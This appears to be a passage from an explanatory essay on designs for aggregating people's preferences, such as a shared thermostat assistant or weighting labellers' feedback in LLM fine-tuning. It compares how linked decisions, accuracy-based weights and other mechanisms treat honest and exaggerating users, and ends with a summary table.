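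One forced lie can lead to another, as Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) point out in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*. In a restaurant version of their example, someone has three dinners and must ask once each for Thai, pizza and Indian food. She wants Thai, Thai and pizza. She could lie only once, by asking for Indian on the second night, but she can't stand Indian food when she is in the mood for Thai. So she asks for pizza that night, and then has to ask for Indian on the third. The comment corrects the original definition of approximate honesty to allow for such cases, and confirms that the share of lies still shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions grows.

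The budget does more lasting harm to someone whose preferences are unusual. Suppose it follows the bell curve from earlier. The woman with poor circulation wants 29 every evening, but she may ask for 26 or more on only about two evenings in a hundred, and her requests must average 20 over time, like everyone else's. The discounting assistant that used the same bell curve treated her better, because it counted her request as 26.3 each time.

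The three housemates have the same problem, because their ideals don't change from one evening to the next. The proof assumes that each person's preferences vary according to a known distribution, so it doesn't cover people with fixed, differing preferences. The assistant could give each housemate her own budget, but only if it knew how often she really wants each temperature. If it learned this from her past requests, she could exaggerate early on to get a more generous budget.

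### Giving more weight to people who have been accurate

An assistant could also base people's influence on their past reports. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a developer who collects feedback in rounds and combines it in a weighted average. Developers usually give every labeller the same weight. In Hao and Duan's scheme, the developer does not know at first who is most accurate, but adjusts the weights after each round according to how accurate each labeller's feedback was. A labeller who misreports in one round therefore risks having less influence in later ones.

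Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that this scheme assumes labellers want to influence the system's estimate of what people prefer. Real labellers may care only about how the finished model behaves, and a lie that distorts the estimate may not change its behaviour.

Judging the accuracy of feedback also requires something to compare it with. If labellers are judging whether a summary contains a mistake, the developer can check their answers. The assistant cannot check a housemate's ideal temperature, so it might use agreement with the group instead. Suppose it halved the weight of whoever was furthest from the group's temperature each evening. The first housemate, who honestly asks for 18, would have his weight halved after the first evening, and the temperature would rise from 20.67 to 21.2. He would then be even further from the group's temperature, so his weight would be halved again,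 and the thermostat would drift towards 22. Comparing reports with what people set when they are alone would be fairer, but an assistant that had those settings could use them directly.

### The designs side by side

The table compares these designs with discounting. "Intensity" means how strongly people feel, as distinct from which outcome they like best.

| Design | Information needed | Treatment of honest users | Use of intensity | Once users learn the rule |
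|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | How users reason, or how willing they are to exaggerate | Marks them down if it cannot identify them | Cannot tell a strong wish from an exaggerated one | They may exaggerate more, unless lying is costly |
| Learning from costly choices | What people choose when they bear the consequences | Believes them, including those with unusual needs | Mostly shows favourites, not strength of feeling | Honesty remains best, or nearly so, if their own choices matter enough |
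| Medians of estimated weights | Many comparisons from each person, and features the model can adjust independently | Makes honesty nearly safe, but can override a minority with strong views | Mostly ignores it | They can gain little by lying |
| Payments | What outcomes are worth in money, and what the group would choose without each person | Believes them, but charges most to those who shift the outcome at others' expense | Uses it fully, as measured by willingness to pay | Honesty remains best, apart from estimation errors |
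| Linked decisions | How often people hold each preference | Works well for typical users, but forces unusual ones to lie | Lets people save strong claims for when they matter | They are mostly honest if there are many decisions |
| Weights based on accuracy | An independent check on what people report | Rewards them if the check is sound, but can silence a minority if it only measures agreement | Uses only what the reports contain | They have a reason to protect their future influence |
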